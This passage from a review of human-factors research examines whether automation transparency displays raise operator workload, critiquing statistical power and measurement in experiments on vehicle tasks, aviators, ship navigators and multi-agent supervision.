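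The researchers predicted that more information would raise workload. NASA-TLX scores averaged 38.1, 37.2 and 41.4 in the three groups, and the researchers concluded that workload had not increased.

The third group's average was 3.3 points above the first group's. The published standard deviations give a standard error of about 6.3 points for that difference, and a 95% confidence interval from −9.6 to 16.2. The fullest display could therefore have changed workload by anywhere from a drop of almost 10 points to a rise of 16. If the true rise were 3.3 points, the researchers would have needed more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

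Boyce and colleagues report only one NASA-TLX test, which found no significant difference between groups in the pattern across the six subscales (p = 0.75). The published averages imply an F statistic of about 0.25 for the overall scores, so a test of those would also have found no significant difference. The students gave a quick rating during each of the six scenarios, and those ratings did not differ between groups either.

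Boyce and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They describe the experiment as better suited as a pilot study and suggest testing the same people with every display. However, the abstract reports only that there were no significant effects on workload.

### What a rating can leave out

Even with a larger sample, a workload rating could miss the kind of work that a display adds. The overall NASA-TLX score combines six aspects of a task, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a participant picks mental demand in five of the 15 pairs used to weight them and frustration in two. If an explanation raises mental demand by 6 points and lowers frustration by 15, the first change adds 2 points to the overall score and the second subtracts 2. The score stays the same, although the participant has thought harder and been less annoyed. Frustration differed by about 15 points between two of the groups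 in the convoy experiment, so a shift of that size is plausible. The subscale test that Boyce and colleagues ran could reveal such a shift, but with 15 people per group, the shift would have to be large.

The timing of the questionnaire also matters. Vogl and colleagues note that it takes too long to fill in while people are working, so researchers hand it out afterwards. Suppose an operator's load is 40 for all of a ten-minute session except 20 seconds, when the automation fails and making sense of a crowded display raises it to 90. The average load is 41.7. A study of 34 people would detect that 1.7-point difference only about one time in nine, although those 20 seconds may be the ones that matter most. People may not average their experience so evenly, and a bad moment might dominate their memory and push the rating up, but a single score still couldn't show when the strain occurred.

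Shorter and more frequent ratings make small differences in workload easier to detect. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment rated their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission. With the sparser display, their ratings differed by only 0.13 of a standard deviation between missions with high and low automation confidence, but the difference was highly significant (t = 4.44). Each participant rated 100 missions with that display, which allowed many comparisons within the same person. A null result from ratings like these is more informative than one from a single questionnaire per group.

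Even frequent workload ratings can stay level while performance changes. Vogl and colleagues had 24 Army aviators simultaneously watch for warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel. An automated assistant took over some of these tasks, or suggested doing so, when it estimated their workload was too high. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds at which the assistant would act.

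NASA-TLX scores averaged about 61 both with and without the panel, and neither ratings taken every 30 seconds nor pupil size showed a significant effect. But scores for multitasking and for watching the lights differed clearly between the two displays. Vogl and colleagues interpret the difference as harm from the panel, whereas the averages in their table suggest that performance was better with it. Because the direction is uncertain, their advice to use opaque displays by default needs clarification before anyone relies on it. Either way, performance differed without a matching difference in the workload ratings.

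Workload ratings and performance don't always change together, because people have some control over their effort. Operators with capacity to spare can respond to a harder display by trying harder, which raises their ratings and protects their performance. Operators who are already doing all they can, or who have decided how much effort the job deserves, will do some part of the job worse, and their ratings may not change. The nuclear crews who missed more deviations without reporting more workload could belong to either of these two groups.

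*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-offs* (2025) criticises the general assumption that good automation must lower workload. High workload may be acceptable, or even necessary, when people manage complex tasks that depend on one another. By the same reasoning, an unchanged workload rating doesn't show that a display is harmless, so researchers also have to measure how well people do the rest of their job.

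Studies that measure both workload and task performance should keep the two apart. Vogl and colleagues combined aviators' ratings, bodily signals and task scores in a single analysis, counting poorer performance as higher workload. It found a significant effect of transparency on "cognitive workload", though none of the ratings had changed significantly. A designer could easily take this to mean that the aviators felt more strain.

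### Information that nobody uses

Extra information on a display adds no reading effort if operators ignore it. After the squad-member experiment, Boyce and colleagues asked which parts of the display people had used or found useful. Of the 15 students with the fullest display, 12 named the icons for the robot's current state, three named the zones, and none named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. The researchers suggest that these students had fallen back on the most basic information. If so, their workload scores provide little evidence of how much effort it takes to use a forecast.

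But these answers don't prove that students in the third group ignored the rest. Only three of them named the zones, yet the group scored 81% on the type of hazard the robot had last passed through. Students who saw the zones but not the forecasts scored 79%, and students without zones scored 37%. Most of the third group must therefore have read the zones. Some may have looked at the forecasts too, though they had little reason to, since none of the questions required a forecast. A fair test of how much effort a display demands needs questions that people can't answer without it.

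Students in the 2025 vehicle experiments chose the full graphs on only 41% of missions, which Tatasciore and colleagues attribute partly to a general preference for making decisions with as little mental effort as possible. People who decline an optional display may well ignore one that is always on the screen, but there would be no click to show that they had ignored it.

Operators may even use such shortcuts to keep their workload steady. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* notes that checking advice less can be a strategic way to manage workload. An operator who checks less when the screen is full may therefore report the same workload but miss more errors.

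#### Telling neglect from easy use

Eye tracking can show whether people look at the added information, and the squad-member participants whose fixations lengthened clearly looked at something. But when people don't look, the reason is unclear. Vogl and colleagues scored less time spent looking at automated tasks as greater trust in the automation, though a sceptic could call it neglect.

Tatasciore and colleagues also propose "unmasking", in which each item stays covered until the participant uncovers it. The computer records what people consult, in what order and for how long. But uncovering an item takes some effort, so people may consult less than they would on an ordinary display.

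Response times can sometimes show that operators did not ignore the display, as in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. Fast responses are harder to interpret, because operators can respond quickly either when a display is easy or when they haven't read it.

The most useful evidence would come from agent errors that the added information makes easier to detect. Operators who ignore this information should accept as much bad advice as they do with a plain display. Those who use it should reject more bad advice, and should take longer only if using it requires a lot of effort. The pooled vehicle results fit none of these patterns well, since people decided faster but did not reject more bad advice. Perhaps they looked at the outlined winner in each graph and skipped the sums above it. That would be easier than ignoring the graphs and working from the map, but it wouldn't reveal the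 agent's mistakes.

A short experiment could find no extra workload because its participants have not yet learned to use the display. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the full graphs made no difference to accuracy or speed for people who used them in the first block of 50 missions. In the third block, people with the graphs were better at telling good advice from bad (d = 0.60) and made correct decisions faster (d = 0.66) than people without them. Each comparison involved different people, about 30 per display, so the estimates are rough.

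### Why the null results still count

Low power easily explains one null result, but it is a weaker explanation for a long run of them. Suppose six independent teams each test two groups of 20 people. If transparency raised workload by 0.8 of a standard deviation, all six would miss it only about once in 1,000 times. The chance that all six would miss it is about 8% for a rise of 0.5 and about 38% for a rise of 0.3. Repeated nulls therefore make a large rise very unlikely and a moderate one doubtful, but a small rise remains quite possible.

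Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude, in part, that transparency did not cause information overload in most studies. This is a weaker claim than that transparency adds no workload, and it has better support. The calculation also assumes that every team reports its results, but one of the 17 studies in their review used two workload questionnaires and did not report the results of either.

The significant falls in workload are stronger evidence than the null results, because low statistical power is unlikely to explain them. In the vehicle task, workload fell in several separate samples, so a hidden rise is no longer plausible for those comparisons.

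Those falls could still reflect neglect, but the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues makes that less likely. Participants had to judge whether the displayed information was accurate, so ignoring the fuller display couldn't explain why they did better with it.

But both displays in that experiment already showed the agent's scores, so the fall in workload doesn't show that the fuller display adds no burden compared with a display that has no added information.

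## Whether the finding holds for hurried, busy or high-stakes work

In most of the vehicle experiments, participants make one decision at a time and risk losing at most part of a small bonus. Operators outside the laboratory may have less time, other tasks, or lives depending on their decisions. If extra information takes up mental capacity, they should feel the strain sooner than a student with capacity to spare. But if the display spares them some of the reasoning, they may also benefit more.

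To test whether the finding holds under pressure, researchers have to vary both the demands of the task and how much the display shows. In an invented example, average workload in calm conditions is 40 with a sparse display and 38 with a fuller one, and a tight time limit raises the sparse-display score to 60. The 20-point rise shows that time pressure increases workload. To tell whether transparency makes hurried work harder, researchers also need the workload score for the fuller display under the same time limit.

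| Workload when hurried, fuller display | Compared with the sparse display | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2 points lower, as in calm conditions | 0 |
| 66 | 6 points higher | +8 |
| 50 | 10 points lower | −8 |

The interaction is a difference between two differences:

(fuller − sparse when hurried) − (fuller − sparse when calm).

A score of 66 would mean that the display helps people when they are calm but burdens them when they are hurried, while a score of 50 would mean that it reduces some of the strain of hurrying.

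It is hard to detect whether pressure changes a display's effect on workload. In a balanced experiment, the standard error of this interaction is about twice that of the display's average effect, so researchers need about four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same size as the average effect. Few transparency experiments are that large, so a report of "no interaction" is fairly weak evidence that a display works equally well under pressure.

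### Less time

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants in the vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. The shorter limit was probably demanding, because correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average in the group's other 2024 experiment, which also had a 25-second limit. A 12-second limit would cut off many of the slower ones.

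Accuracy fell and perceived workload rose under the shorter time limit. High transparency improved accuracy, trust in the Recommender and its perceived usability, but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

The display may still have helped people when they were hurried. Suppose the shorter time limit cut accuracy from 80% to 70% with the sparse display and from 86% to 76% with the fuller one. Transparency would not have reduced the loss, but hurried people would still have made better decisions with the fuller display, so a designer would choose it for urgent work.

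Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) report that transparency improved accuracy in this experiment without raising perceived workload. However, they add that participants mainly accepted more good advice and became more inclined to agree, as in the group's pooled results.

Hurried people might use the graphs this way because they lack time for a full check. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to compare each of the six bars with the map and four more to add up the weightings and respond. A full check then takes 16 seconds, which fits within the longer limit but not the shorter one. With 12 seconds, the operator can check four bars and has to trust the other two. Checking four is enough to confirm much of the good advice, but the operator will miss an error in either of the other two.

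Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information. Their results are compatible with this, but accuracy would also fall if hurried people made more mistakes reading the map, whichever display they had. Records of where participants looked could help distinguish these explanations.

A fixed limit for each decision also leaves out one feature of urgent work, which is that decisions can pile up. If requests arrive at random, on average every 15 seconds, and decisions take an average of 12 seconds but vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

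wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ = s / 15 and s is the average decision time in seconds.

When s is 12, the wait is 48 seconds. A display that saves one second per decision, as the fuller one did in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, would cut the wait to about 30 seconds. A display that adds two seconds would raise it to more than three minutes. An effect on decision time, good or bad, could therefore matter a great deal in a busy control room even if it hardly matters in a quiet one.

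### More than one task

The University of Western Australia group also tested the vehicle task with and without extra work the operator had to do unaided. According to Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), transparency did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they had this extra work. They suggest that participants in both this experiment and the time-pressure experiment did not make the best use of the fuller display to verify advice.

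Transparency did not increase decision time or perceived workload in this experiment either. Participants again became more inclined to agree with the Recommender, which could free up attention for a second task, but they also got better overall at telling good advice from bad.

An unchanged workload rating is harder to interpret when people have other work to do. Suppose the graphs save an operator three seconds per mission. An operator with nothing else to do can rest for those three seconds and may report less workload, but one with a second task will probably use the time to do that task better, and may feel just as busy. A study that measured only workload could miss a benefit of transparency as easily as a drawback.

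#### Army aviators with four tasks

The Army aviators in the study by Vogl and colleagues, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, were much busier than the students in the vehicle task. They did four tasks at once in each of four ten-minute sessions. The automated assistant performed the tasks at about the level of a novice or slightly better, so handing everything over to it was not always the best choice.

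In two of the sessions, the aviators had the extra panel, which showed the assistant's estimate of their workload over the previous ten seconds and the next five. The estimate came from a model of how the tasks interfere with one another. The panel also gave the aviators some control over how the assistant made decisions, which was another thing to think about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra information.

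The next table splits the workload ratings by display and by whether the assistant reassigned tasks automatically or only suggested it.

| How tasks changed hands | Display | NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | Workload during the task, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | No panel | 61.1 | 5.4 |
| Automatically | Panel | 62.2 | 5.5 |
| By suggestion | No panel | 61.8 | 5.0 |
| By suggestion | Panel | 59.9 | 5.2 |

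The aviators were clearly working hard, but the panel made no significant difference to how busy they felt, whichever way tasks changed hands.

The effects on awareness were larger. The simulator paused at unpredictable moments, and aviators answered questions such as which tasks had been automated in the previous round. When the assistant made changes automatically, comprehension scores averaged 0.70 out of 1 without the panel and 0.57 with it. When it only made suggestions, they averaged 0.85 and 0.82. Aviators may have lost track of their tasks more easily when they had to watch a panel while tasks came and went without their consent. This could be a drawback of transparency in busy work, but it depended heavily on whether the assistant made changes automatically.

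On questions about what would happen next, the published average scores are higher with the panel than without it, at 0.72 against 0.21 with automatic changes and 0.54 against 0.36 with suggestions. Yet Vogl and colleagues write that aviators anticipated events better without the panel. Their text and averages conflict in a similar way on multitasking scores. A simple mix-up of the column headings can't explain both conflicts, because correcting it would also reverse the comprehension result, where the text and averages match.

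Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel during demanding phases of flight, such as flying close to the ground, and using it for training or in quieter periods. But all four of their sessions were demanding, so they can't show that the panel becomes more burdensome as demand rises, or that it is harmless when demand is low. To support the recommendation, they would need to repeat the comparison with one or two tasks instead of four.

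### Costlier mistakes

High stakes may make people work harder even when the task stays the same. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues used financial incentives to make mistakes more costly on some missions than on others. Participants could check the decision aid's advice with a calculator, but each use cost them money. One group had a more transparent display than the other.

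On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the bad advice and reported higher workload. Loft and colleagues don't think the added workload is necessarily a problem, since people made better use of the aid. Taking more care over a dangerous decision should probably feel like more effort.

The more transparent display reduced checks without changing workload or accuracy. It also removed the extra time that people otherwise spent on decisions in high-risk missions. This interaction is favourable if speed is the aim, but people usually take longer over important decisions because they are being careful, so the shorter decision times could reflect either efficiency or lost vigilance.

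#### When skipping a check makes sense

A simple calculation shows how the two differ. The value of using the calculator on a mission is

p × (k − s) × L,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, k is the share of wrong advice that the operator catches with the calculator, s is the share they would catch without it, and L is the cost of a wrong decision. The formula assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject good advice.

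Suppose the aid is wrong 20% of the time, and an operator with a sparse display catches 40% of its errors without the calculator and 90% with it. Using the calculator is then worth 40 cents if a wrong decision costs $4, and 10 cents if it costs $1. If each use costs 20 cents, a sensible operator would use it only on the high-risk missions, which is what the participants tended to do.

If a fuller display lets the operator catch 80% of the errors just by looking, the calculator is worth only 8 cents, even on a high-risk mission. The efficient choice is then to stop using it, although the operator will miss slightly more errors.

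But the display may only make the advice look more convincing. If the operator still catches just 40% of the errors unaided, giving up the calculator is a loss of vigilance, because it saves 20 cents and costs 40. In both cases the operator checks less, decides faster and may report the same workload, so only the operator's performance when the advice is wrong can distinguish the two.

Loft and colleagues found no change in accuracy with the fuller display, which is some evidence against a large loss of vigilance. If checking had been helping much and people had stopped doing it without gaining anything in return, accuracy should have fallen. But in an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people reject less of the bad advice and become worse at telling good advice from bad, according to Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 paper.

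The display's value also depends heavily on where it gets its information. With a calculator, operators can work out the answer for themselves. If they rely on the Recommender's graphs instead, their check is no longer independent and can fail at the same time as the advice. They then save effort on most missions but may be misled on the few where the aid is wrong.

#### A second attempt with less at stake

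Tatasciore and colleagues varied risk again in the first of their 2025 experiments, with 73 students. The display marked each mission as low or high risk, and the students knew that a wrong choice would reduce their bonus, and by more on a high-risk mission. Risk did not affect accuracy or decision time, and it did not change the effect of transparency.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that transparency removed the extra time spent on risky missions, because the students here spent no extra time on them. They may have felt that little was at stake, since the largest possible bonus was 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, an average of 20 cents each. They also had no calculator, so those who wanted to be more careful could only look longer at the screen. The workload ratings can't be used to compare low-risk and high-risk missions, because the students gave them after each block,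 and each block mixed both kinds.

Neither experiment had stakes close to those of the military decisions that Tatasciore and colleagues have in mind, in which a mistake may damage equipment or kill people. Such stakes could make operators check everything, whatever the display contains. Fear could also narrow their attention, which might make extra information harder to use. Experiments with only small sums of money at stake can't show which is more likely.

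### Harder situations

A situation can be demanding because there is more to understand. Van de Merwe and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted a collision-avoidance system's displays in 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

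The displays were probably better suited to their users than most. According to Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, then developed the displays in workshops with five.

Complex traffic increased the navigators' mental workload at every level of transparency, and there was no sign that the fuller displays added to it when the traffic was complex. These workload results resemble those from the time-pressure experiment. In both, people clearly felt the extra demand, and the display neither increased nor reduced their workload.

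Navigators did, however, take longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic also slowed them at every level of transparency.

How much this matters depends on how soon the navigator has to act. Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close the distance by about 15 metres per second. If the added reasoning takes five seconds to read, the ships are about 77 metres closer by the time the navigator finishes. That is negligible if they are several kilometres apart, but not if one has just come around a bend in a narrow channel. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using such displays when time is critical.

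But transparency also helped the navigators understand more. Researchers often divide situation awareness into noticing what is there (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and anticipating what will happen (level 3). Complex traffic generally impaired awareness, but transparency cancelled this effect at level 2, and navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a display offsetting the effect of a more demanding situation.

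Some of that protection may come from how the researchers measured it. When the display shows the system's reasoning, a person can answer questions about that reasoning by reading the screen. Otherwise, they have to work out the answer themselves, and heavy traffic makes that harder while affecting reading less. Transparency still helps a navigator who needs to know why the system is turning, but it may not help them spot a danger the system has missed.

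### More agents

A supervisor may also have too many agents to follow. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* reports two experiments with simulated agents. One agent helped operators assign uncrewed vehicles, and the other was a partly autonomous system for keeping a vessel in position.

In the first experiment, workload rose with the number and complexity of the agents. People supervising more agents also had poorer situation awareness and lost track of what the automation was doing. In the second experiment, which varied transparency and the type of agent, greater transparency lowered workload, improved situation awareness and performance, and kept people more involved.

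This fall in workload adds to evidence from some earlier experiments that transparency can help supervisors. But the researchers varied the number of agents in one experiment and transparency in the other, so they could not test whether transparency helps more or less as the number of agents grows. Their advice is sensible but doesn't rest on such a test. They recommend limiting the number of agents first if a designer can improve only one thing, and using transparency when people have to work with several agents.

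The number of agents probably matters, because a display's effect on the supervisor's time is repeated for each agent. Suppose a supervisor looks at each agent once a minute, and a fuller display adds two seconds of reading to each look. If it also saves a 15-second search for an explanation on one look in five, it saves an average of one second per look, which is two seconds a minute with two agents and ten seconds with ten. If the search is needed on only one look in ten, the display instead adds half a second per look, or five seconds a minute with ten agents. A delay that nobody notices in an experiment with one agent could therefore become serious in a control room with ten.

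The next table brings these experiments together. Its last column shows whether the effect of transparency changed with the demand.

| Condition | Participants | Workload | Time | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds instead of 25 (Tatasciore and Loft) | People doing the vehicle task | Higher under pressure; not raised by transparency | Set by the experimenters | Transparency did not offset the harm |
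| Additional unaided work (University of Western Australia) | People doing the vehicle task | Not raised by transparency | Not lengthened by transparency | Transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy |
| Costlier mistakes (Loft and colleagues) | People doing a similar vehicle task | Higher at high risk; unchanged by transparency | Longer at high risk with the sparser display | Transparency removed the extra time |
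| Costlier mistakes (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) | 73 students | Not compared by risk | No effect of risk or transparency | None found for accuracy or time |
| Complex traffic (van de Merwe and colleagues) | 34 navigators | Higher in complex traffic; unchanged by transparency | Longer in complex traffic and when the display included reasoning | Transparency protected understanding, but not workload or time |
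| More agents (*The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload*) | People working with simulated agents | Higher with more agents; lower with transparency | No separate result | Not tested |
| Four tasks at once (Vogl and colleagues) | 24 Army aviators | Ratings unchanged by transparency | No separate result | Not tested, because demand was always high |
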